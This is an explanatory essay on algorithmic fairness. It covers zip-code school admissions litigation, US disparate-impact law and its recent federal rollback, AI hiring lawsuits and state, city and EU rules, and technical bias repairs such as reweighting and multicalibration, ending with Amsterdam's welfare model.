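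In 2021 Philadelphia announced that it would guarantee a place at four sought-after high schools to any qualified pupil from six zip codes, while qualified pupils from elsewhere had to enter a lottery for the remaining places. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sherice Sargent's daughter, who is Black, qualified for one of the four but lived outside the six zip codes and was not admitted, though she got a place at another selective school. The district recalculates its list every year according to which areas are most underrepresented. For the latest admissions round, it added two zip codes and dropped two others, whose pupils lost the guarantee because of other children's results (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

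Area rules still have advantages. A school already knows its pupils' addresses, so it does not have to ask families about their income or race, and nobody misses out by failing to return a form. Where a school has reliable records of family income, it can use those instead and reach most of the 300 poor pupils the district bonus misses. But some harms, such as polluted air or a weak local school, affect everyone who lives in an area. A better-off child in a neighbourhood with weak schools has a reasonable claim to help with that disadvantage.

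Infection is another harm that depends partly on place, since people catch diseases from those around them. In March 2021 California set aside 40% of its Covid-19 vaccine doses for the quarter of its zip codes with the worst living conditions, based on an index of factors such as income, housing and education. These areas had had about 40% of the state's cases and deaths, but people in the best-off areas were getting vaccinated almost twice as fast. Vaccinating a well-paid resident of a crowded area still helped to protect the neighbours, so favouring someone who was not disadvantaged was less wasteful than in school admissions. However, the doses had to reach people who lived in these areas. Earlier that year, people from wealthier areas had obtained appointment codes meant for hard-hit communities.

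### What courts and the federal government accept

Area rules have appealed to many US officials mainly because they may be lawful where racial preferences are not. The Supreme Court struck down race-based college admissions in 2023, but it has not decided how far a school may go in choosing race-neutral criteria to change its racial mix. Lower courts disagree, and much of the disagreement is about which baseline to use.

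Suppose an ethnic group makes up 20% of a city's children and 30% of the applicants to its selective schools. A new admissions rule based on area cuts the group's share of places from 45% to 32%. The group loses more than a quarter of its places but is still overrepresented relative to both the applicants and the city's children.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Boston's zip code plan in 2023 because White and Asian pupils had not fallen below such a benchmark. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2024. Connecticut Public's *Supreme Court rejects challenge to Boston's school admissions policy* (2024) noted that this was the second time since the college ruling that the justices had turned down a case about admissions based on geography. Parents sued again over the tiers. A judge dismissed their case in March 2026, comparing each group's share of places with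 its share of the school-age population, and GBH (2026) reported that the parents would appeal.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, took a different view of Philadelphia's plan in February 2026. The official whose office picked the six zip codes testified that the office had looked only at which areas sent the fewest pupils to the four schools. But the school board had also set a target of raising the Black and Hispanic share of qualified pupils from 33.8% to at least 52%, and another official had testified that race was "always a consideration". Judge Hardiman wrote that a jury could reasonably find both a racial purpose and a racial impact. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the court considered the racial make-up of the zip codes, the preference's guarantee of a place, and the preference's connection with the racial target.

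That decision sent the case back for trial without finding the plan unlawful. The district settled in July for $650,000 and kept its zip code preference, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A lawsuit about Philly schools’ special-admissions process is officially over* (2026).

In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case that could settle the matter. It concerns selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, where pupils enter a lottery if they score well enough compared with pupils at similar schools. Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026), who represent the parents suing the county, compare the required scores on a single countywide scale in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*. They calculate that pupils at the schools with the least poverty, where many Asian American children are concentrated, needed a mathematics score at the 93rd percentile to enter one of the lotteries,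 while pupils at the schools with the most poverty needed one at the 60th.

The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils still received a share of places at least as large as their share of applicants (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The justices will decide whether parents must first show that a policy harmed a racial group by that measure (Modan, 2026, *Supreme Court takes case on K-12 admissions policies*). The parents' lawyers argue that such a benchmark lets officials set a racial target and reach it through a neutral rule without ever having to answer questions about their motives. The county says that its lottery is colour-blind.

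The parents have identified a gap, because a policy can treat individuals differently by race without pushing any group below its share. But using the old intake as the baseline assumes the old system was fair. Philadelphia's old system sometimes admitted unqualified pupils through family or personal connections.

The federal government has moved against rules that target areas for a racial purpose. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance, which Hellman quotes, to organisations that receive federal money. It lists "geographic targeting" among the neutral criteria that are illegal under federal law if an organisation designs or applies them to advantage or disadvantage people by race. The guidance doesn't bind the courts, but an organisation that ignores it risks an investigation or losing its funding.

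The federal government has dropped some geographic criteria but kept others. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind Justice40, a programme that aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain climate and environmental spending to disadvantaged communities. The tool for identifying those communities used census tracts and left out race. Six months later, Trump signed a law that made Opportunity Zones permanent. These give tax breaks to people who invest in selected census tracts, most of which are low-income.

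A rule based on intention restricts deliberate remedies more than accidental harm. A school board that picks zip codes to admit more Black pupils could be breaking the law. But a court would find no racial purpose behind a lender's model that learned by itself to refuse applicants from the same zip codes. Hellman points out that, on this view, machine learning would involve almost no proxy discrimination. Anyone challenging the lender would have to rely on laws that apply to the results of a decision as well as the reasons for it.

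## What the law requires and forbids

US law covers unequal treatment and unequal results. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected attribute, as when an employer rejects an applicant for being a woman. Disparate impact means harming a protected group disproportionately through a neutral-looking policy, whatever the motive. An employer can defend such a policy as a business necessity, according to Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire*.

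The doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a Supreme Court case of 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. Far fewer Black workers than White workers met these requirements, and the company had not shown that they measured anyone's ability to do the work. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. A case under Title VII has three steps:

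1. The applicant identifies a practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less disparity.

The four-fifths rule matters only at step 1. A hiring model with an impact ratio of 0.6 may be lawful if its scores predict good work and nobody can identify a better alternative.

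### When a repair counts as discrimination

Suppose a model scores 100 men and 100 women, and an employer interviews everyone with at least 70 points. If 50 men and 35 women reach that threshold, the impact ratio is 0.7, and the employer risks a disparate-impact claim. Lowering the threshold for women to 65 lets through ten more women and raises the ratio to 0.9. But a woman with 67 points now gets an interview and a man with 67 does not because of his sex, which is disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids this repair in hiring, since it bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests.

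The Supreme Court dealt with a less direct repair in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had given firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant, which 58% of White candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. No Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued it for disparate treatment. The court ruled for the firefighters, five to four, holding that an employer needs strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case before it takes a race-based step to avoid one. A low impact ratio isn't enough, because the exam may be a good test of the job.

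The court also said that employers may consider fairness to all races while they design a test, before anyone takes it. That suggests developers face less legal risk if they compare several models during development and then apply one model and one threshold to everyone. How far this reasoning protects a developer who uses race or sex during training is unsettled.

In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang points out that most technical repairs use protected attributes or proxies for them, while US legal doctrine strongly favors decisions that are blind to them. Some companies avoid even measuring bias for fear the results could be used against them. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed to protect housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used no protected attributes or close proxies and predicted something valid, such as credit risk.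 This rule would have caught a lender that fed race into its model but missed one whose model inferred race from many weak clues. The department dropped the provision from its final rule.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In a 2024 joint statement, the Justice Department and other agencies promised to apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. A year later, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The White House argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that the doctrine is unconstitutional because it requires organisations to rebalance outcomes by race.

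This objection has some force, since adjusting the numbers may cost an employer less than proving a test is valid. But the doctrine doesn't require equal outcomes, because an employer wins if its test is valid and there is no better alternative.

The order directs agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Critics at The Leadership Conference say in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order also pushes agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift earlier settlements.

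In employment, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) now prioritizes disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*. In December 2026, it approved withdrawing its selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, as SHRM reported. These guidelines apply to each job separately, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so they can expose a gap that a vendor's pooled data hides. But they call for comparisons by race and by sex, not for combinations of the two, so a model that rejects only Black women could pass.

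Withdrawing the guidelines does not repeal the law. The EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan that, under Title VII, it can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. According to the commission's summary, quoted by the National Law Review, other agencies may go on using the guidelines.

The commission also voted 2–1 to stop collecting figures on the race and sex of companies' workers, which it had used for six decades to look for discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*). Those reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not show whom a screening tool rejected. But they broke down each job category by race and sex together, which would reveal a company with almost no Black women in its skilled jobs.

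Employers also have less protection if they try to correct a gap. Guidelines from 1979 described when employers could consider race or sex in responding to an adverse impact they had found. The EEOC has withdrawn them, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main fair-lending rule, Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The same change restricts special-purpose credit programmes, through which lenders direct loans to disadvantaged groups (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The bureau had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead of disparate impact (Venable, 2026, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). That approach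 could catch a lender whose managers wrote that they wanted fewer Black customers, but it would miss the lender in the first example, with its impact ratio of 0.67, if the gap came from a model nobody had designed to discriminate.

It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's new reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes that the old rule, in force since 1977, said Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims, so mortgage applicants have another way to sue.

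The retreat matters most for schools, hospitals and other bodies that receive federal money. The order told the attorney general to begin repealing or amending the disparate-impact rules that apply to them, according to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025). Individuals have been unable to sue under those rules since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so only the agencies can enforce them.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

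Job applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact cases under Title VII. The best-known case about hiring software is Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, whose products many large employers use to handle applications. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, first sued in 2023 (WSB-TV, 2026, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

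A federal court in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join a claim of age discrimination. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The case now includes claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights law did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it would expose the company to the laws of every other state instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

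These rulings decide which claims can go ahead, not whether the software discriminates. A lawsuit can force a vendor to hand over data that outside auditors can't get, and can cover age and disability, which many audits leave out. The plaintiffs would still need figures for each job, because pooling data across Workday's clients could hide gaps or create them.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of AI to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case two weeks later, arguing that the law denied people equal protection. It objected that companies would have to prevent unintentional disparities, and that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The government wrote in its complaint that this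 "compels discrimination", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

A federal court temporarily blocked Colorado's 2024 AI law on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In mid-May, before that law had taken effect, the governor signed a bipartisan replacement (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

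Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and education. An organisation must tell people that it uses an automated system. If the system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review, which the organisation must provide as far as is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, access to the underlying evidence and the authority to overturn the decision, and may not simply defer to the system.

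The law requires no bias test and sets no ratio. It would help a borrower whose file contains someone else's missed payments, but it would do little for one whose score a model lowers because of their zip code, since the zip code is accurate and the law gives no right to correct scores. A person reviewing one refusal at a time would also not notice that the model refuses Black women far more often than anyone else.

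Other parts of the law could matter more for bias. Colorado's existing discrimination law still applies, and courts must divide liability between the developer and the organisation using the system according to their fault. A vendor usually can't use a contract to make its client pay for the vendor's own discrimination. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give violators 60 days to fix a violation. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Jordan Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

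California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply only to systems that substantially replace human judgement, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a human. There is an exception for tools used solely to assess ability in hiring or admissions, if they work and do not unlawfully discriminate. This gives employers a reason to test them.

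The federal government has not broadly overridden state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Executive Order 14281 directs the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact (National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*). Another order, in December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override it.

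### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is unusual in requiring specific calculations. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

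Checking combinations of race and sex makes this audit better at detecting fairness gerrymandering than checking each separately. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, it would report an impact ratio of zero for Black women. However, the law lets auditors leave out very small groups, as the pymetrics audit did with Native American women. The law also doesn't require tests for age or disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley is suing.

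The law also lets an audit pool data from many employers. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. A vendor can therefore publish ratios above 0.8 while its models fail the four-fifths test in dozens of individual jobs, as the 2026 hiring study found.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the top candidates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the employer interviews the 50 with the highest scores. If 250 men and 250 women score above the median, the auditor finds no gap, even if all 50 people interviewed are men.

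| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Interviewed | 40 (8%) | 10 (2%) | 0.25 |

The published audit would show perfect equality, although men were four times as likely to get an interview.

The law leaves the most important decisions to the employer. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool if other discrimination laws allow it. The employer also decides whether the law applies. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. An employer whose recruiters also weigh other evidence may conclude that its tool is exempt.

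Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, since some may not use the tools the law covers and others may have decided they were exempt. Enforcement has also been weak. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that the city had checked 32 companies and identified one violation. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

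### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates how developers prepare their data, rather than setting a ratio that a system's outcomes must meet. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and policing. Developers must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, and as free of errors as possible. They must look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to prevent them, and identify gaps in the data.

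These duties address many of the defects described earlier. Developers have to state what their data are supposed to measure, which should expose the use of health care costs as a label for illness, for example. The article also specifically covers feedback loops, such as when police repeatedly patrol the same district because of their own records. But it doesn't specify a fairness measure or list subgroups, so a developer might never check combinations of sex and ethnicity. Representative data also can't prevent a disparity that arises later, when an employer chooses a threshold.

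The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its developer later significantly changes its design. In the meantime, people can rely on the EU's equality laws, which prohibit disparate impact under the name of indirect discrimination.

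EU privacy law generally restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which can leave developers without the group data they need to check for bias. Article 10 of the Act lets developers of high-risk systems use this information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Sex and age are not on the privacy law's list, so developers can check for bias by sex or age without this permission.

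The safeguards could make an audit harder to repeat. Developers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends, whichever comes first, and may not give other parties access to it. An outside auditor who wanted to check the correction a year later would need another lawful way to learn who belonged to each group.

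## Repairing the model

A developer who finds an unjustified gap between groups can change the training data, the training procedure, or the decisions based on the finished model's scores. All three approaches depend on sound labels and a fairness measure chosen beforehand. US law forbids some repairs, such as separate cut-offs by race or sex on hiring tests.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others during training. Each combination of group and label gets the weight

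P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The top of the fraction is the share of cases the combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is its actual share. Suppose the lender in the first example knew which of the 1,000 applicants would repay. Half of the applicants belong to A, half would repay, and 30% belong to A and would repay, so the weight for that combination is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83.

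| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Group A, would default | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Group B, would repay | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Group B, would default | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

In the weighted data both groups have a repayment rate of 50%, so belonging to B no longer predicts default by itself. Most learning algorithms accept weights, and the lender doesn't need to know a new applicant's group.

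However, reweighting does not guarantee any particular result. In group A, a person who repays now counts for two-thirds as much as one who defaults. If the model can tell the groups apart, directly or through proxies, an applicant from A with a 60% chance of repaying will get a score of 50%. An applicant from B needs only a 40% chance of repaying to get the same score. With a threshold of 50%, the weights act like separate thresholds of 60% for A and 40% for B. In the lender's earlier breakdown, no applicant's chance of repaying was between 40% and 60%, so reweighting would not change a single decision. Real applicants' chances are more spread out, but the developer still has to retrain the model and measure the gap again. The new scores are also no longer calibrated, so the lender can't use them to set interest rates.

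### Penalising gaps during training

A learning algorithm normally looks for the model with the smallest error. In constrained training, it looks for the model with the smallest value of

error + λ × gap,

where λ is a number the developer chooses. The lender's model is wrong about 200 of its 1,000 applicants, an error of 20%, and its selection rates differ by 20 percentage points. Approving 250 people in each group would close the gap but raise the error to 24%. If λ is 0.1, the original model totals 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.22, which beats 0.24, so the algorithm keeps it. If λ is 0.3, the original totals 0.26 and the algorithm switches to the equal model. The developer can instead set a limit, such as a gap of at most five points, and have the algorithm find the most accurate model within it.

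A variant called adversarial debiasing uses a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output. The method penalizes the first model when these predictions are accurate, so the first model learns to produce scores that reveal less about the group.

Constrained training can use every feature to find a way of closing the gap that loses little accuracy, but only someone who controls the training can do it. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports experiments in which constrained training could be more accurate than adjusting decisions afterwards, but in most cases could not make the gaps as small. Adjusting decisions is a much simpler mathematical problem, which a computer can solve exactly.

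### Setting a threshold for each group

The simplest way to adjust decisions is to leave the scores alone and give each group its own threshold. The lender can calculate each group's selection rate or true positive rate at every threshold, then pick a pair of thresholds that makes that rate equal across the groups. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) traces this approach to work by Hardt and colleagues in 2016. It also cites a proof that, if the scores are true probabilities, this gives the most accurate decisions that satisfy the fairness requirement.

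This repair needs no retraining, so a lender can apply it to a model it bought and undo it quickly. But the lender must know every new applicant's group. And if women have one threshold and Black applicants have another, it is unclear which applies to a Black woman. A separate threshold for every combination of ten yes-or-no attributes would mean 1,024 thresholds, many based on a handful of people. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* offers an efficient method for overlapping groups, but its accuracy guarantee depends on the scores being calibrated within those groups.

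### A game between a learner and an auditor

The methods above work on a list of groups, and with many protected attributes the list is too long to write. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by making the audit part of the training. They describe it as a game between two programs, a learner that fits models and an auditor that looks for badly treated subgroups:

1. The learner fits the most accurate model it can.
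2. The auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation, meaning the subgroup's size multiplied by its gap from the overall rate.
3. If the violation is above the tolerance γ, the auditor adds a penalty for that subgroup. For example, if the subgroup has too many false positives, each further false positive in it costs the learner more.
4. The learner fits a new model that balances error against the penalties for all the subgroups found so far.
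5. The auditor checks the average of all the models so far, and the process repeats from step 3.

The resulting system has a collection of models and picks one at random for each new case. A single model would be less reliable because the early ones overcorrect. In the data on crime in US communities, Kearns and colleagues report that the first model was biased against mostly White communities, but the bias had shifted to mostly Black ones by round 7 and back by round 13, with smaller swings after that.

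Kearns and colleagues prove that one version of the game reaches a nearly optimal result in a manageable number of rounds if both programs always find the best answer to their own problem, which no practical program is guaranteed to do. They ran their experiments with a simpler, faster version that uses ordinary linear regression for both programs. The proof also allows a remaining violation of up to γ plus a little more than 1/C, where C is a cap on the auditor's penalties. They set C to 10, so the proof would allow a violation of over 0.1, about four times the largest one found in the crime data before any repair. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its measured results.

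| What the model predicted | Cases | Protected attributes | Error from always guessing the more common outcome | What repair cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High violent crime in a community | 1,994 | 18 | 30% | Error rose from 12% to 16% as the worst violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 |
| Passing the bar exam | 2,053 | 4 | 49% | Each further reduction cost about the same |
| Income of at least $50,000 | 2,021 | 3 | 50% | Some reductions were cheap and others expensive |
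| Students' grades | 396 | 5 | 47% | Error rose by about 2 points as the worst violation fell to zero |

In the crime data, an increase in error from 12% to 16% means wrong predictions for about 80 more communities, or a third more mistakes. Removing the violations entirely raised the error to about 21%, which halved the model's advantage over always guessing "low crime".

Equalising false positive rates on one attribute at a time usually left larger subgroup gaps than the game did, and sometimes raised the error more. In the student data, it raised the error by more than 3 points and never brought the worst subgroup violation below 0.002, while the game removed the violation and raised the error by about 2 points. However, the first improvements on single attributes added almost no error in any dataset, so a developer has little excuse for not making them.

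The game does not always settle. In the income data, the error was still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds. The developer can still record the error and the worst violation after each round, then choose from the models with the best combinations of the two. Since all these results come from the training data, the developer should check the chosen model on new cases.

### Multicalibration

The game equalises decisions. Multicalibration improves the scores, by requiring them to be accurate within every subgroup of a large family. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the idea. In one common form, the requirement is

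|E[Y − f(X) | X in g, f(X) ≈ v]| ≤ α for every subgroup g and every score v,

where f(X) is the person's score, Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and α is the tolerance. In words, among members of a subgroup who have roughly the same score, the average score must be within α of the share who have the outcome.

Suppose 200 applicants all have a score of 60%.

| | Applicants | Score | Share who repay |
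|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 50 | 60% | 80% |
| Black men | 50 | 60% | 40% |
| White women | 50 | 60% | 40% |
| White men | 50 | 60% | 80% |

Fairness gerrymandering can occur in scores as well as decisions. The score is perfectly calibrated for women, men, Black applicants and White applicants, since 60% of each group repay. But it is 20 points too low for Black women, and a lender with a threshold of 70% would refuse them all.

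The correction loop starts from a finished model and a set of cases that played no part in training it:

1. Divide the scores into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. For each subgroup and bin, compare the average score with the share of people who had the outcome.
3. If the difference is larger than α, shift the scores of the people in that subgroup and bin by the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no difference is larger than α. Earlier checks have to be repeated because a correction for one subgroup changes the scores of others that overlap with it.
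5. Save the corrections in a list and apply them in the same order to each new person's score, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

In the example, the loop might first raise Black women's scores to 80%. The Black applicants still scored at 60% are then all men, of whom only 40% repay, so an error that had been cancelled out now shows in the figures for Black applicants as a whole. After three more corrections, every score in the table is right.

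Each correction reduces the model's average squared error by the share of people corrected multiplied by the square of the shift. For Black women, the reduction is 1/4 × 0.2² = 0.01, and the four corrections together reduce the error from 0.24 to 0.20. Because the error can't fall below zero, the loop must eventually stop. Unlike the other repairs, this one improves accuracy on the data used to make the corrections, although *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that it makes the model more complex.

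Multicalibration doesn't close gaps that come from different base rates. In the earlier lending example, the four bands of applicants were calibrated within both groups, but the impact ratio was still 0.67. If the labels are biased, the loop will also make the scores match them more closely in every subgroup.

### When multicalibration is worth the trouble

A well-trained model may already be close to multicalibrated. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They measured calibration error in the worst-off group. An error of 0.05 means that scores are off by roughly five percentage points.

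On data in tables, such as census and credit records, correction improved simple neural networks, random forests and logistic regression by at most 0.01 on most datasets. The exception was mortgage data, where it reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07. For a neural network, this lowered accuracy by about 2%, because the developer had to reserve cases for the correction that could have helped to train the model. On a medical survey with about 10,000 records, the original algorithm raised a neural network's worst-group error from 0.086 to 0.104 and lowered its accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%.

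The results were better for images and text, where there was more data and the models were larger. The worst group's error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detected cancer in tissue images, and from 0.09 to 0.05 for one that rated product reviews. Hansen and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, an older method that applies a single correction curve to everyone. For a model that detected toxic comments, it reduced the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.032, while multicalibration only reduced it to 0.043. A developer should therefore measure calibration in each subgroup first, then try isotonic regression, and use multicalibration only if large errors remain and there is plenty of data.

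*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest known use of multicalibration, at Meta. The method needs a list of attributes, such as age and country, but not a list of groups. It fits decision trees to find where the model's scores are wrong, using the current score as one of the inputs, and repeats this until the error on held-out data stops falling. If the first round would increase that error, it leaves the model unchanged. Hundreds of Meta's models use the method, together making over a million predictions a second. In live tests, it beat a standard single-curve correction on 24 of 27 models. In a separate comparison on 120 models, it reduced overall calibration error for 86% of them.

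These figures show that multicalibration is practical at a very large scale and can improve predictions. They do not show that any group of Meta's users fared better, because they cover accuracy and calibration only for all users together. Tax and colleagues did measure subgroups on public datasets, where their method reduced the error of a logistic regression model by an average of 56%. This does not necessarily contradict Hansen and colleagues, who found little to gain from such models, because the 56% refers to the strength of the statistical evidence that scores are wrong in some subgroup. That evidence grows with the size of the dataset. With 3 million records, as in two of these datasets, it can be overwhelming even if the scores are off by only a point or two.

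### What a repair costs in accuracy

Lenders usually measure a score's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaults. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested repairs on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. The disadvantaged group was defined by ethnicity and social position, attributes the models did not receive.

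| | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, unrepaired | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, unrepaired | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Reweighting raised the impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points, which means that among 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad borrower, the model ranked about 11 more in the wrong order. Adversarial debiasing produced a model that was fairer and more accurate than the unrepaired logistic regression. A lender replacing a simple model with a more powerful one could therefore give up part of the accuracy gain to make the new model fairer.

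The loss of accuracy was larger in the crime data of Kearns and colleagues, where the error rose by four percentage points. They were reducing gaps across a huge number of subgroups defined by 18 attributes, while Alcarva's ratio compares one group with the rest. A repaired model with a ratio of 0.85 could still be unfair to women within the disadvantaged group.

AUC can also misrepresent how much a repair worsens a model's performance. It covers every possible threshold, while a lender uses one and cares about the losses there. And if the labels are biased, a test of accuracy will count some of the repair's improvements as mistakes. In the earlier example of managers who favoured men, a model that gave equally qualified men and women the same score would predict the managers' decisions less accurately, but its scores would better reflect the applicants' qualifications.

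### Amsterdam's welfare model

A repair that works in testing can fail in use, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, the year a scandal broke over a national algorithm used to detect child care benefit fraud. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors, without bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives detailed results from tests the city ran for the journalists.

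The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postal code. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

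The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. A wrongly flagged person might have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. Other measures gave different results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
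| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows bias against Dutch applicants. On the city's measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst, and were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers, which is rare, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

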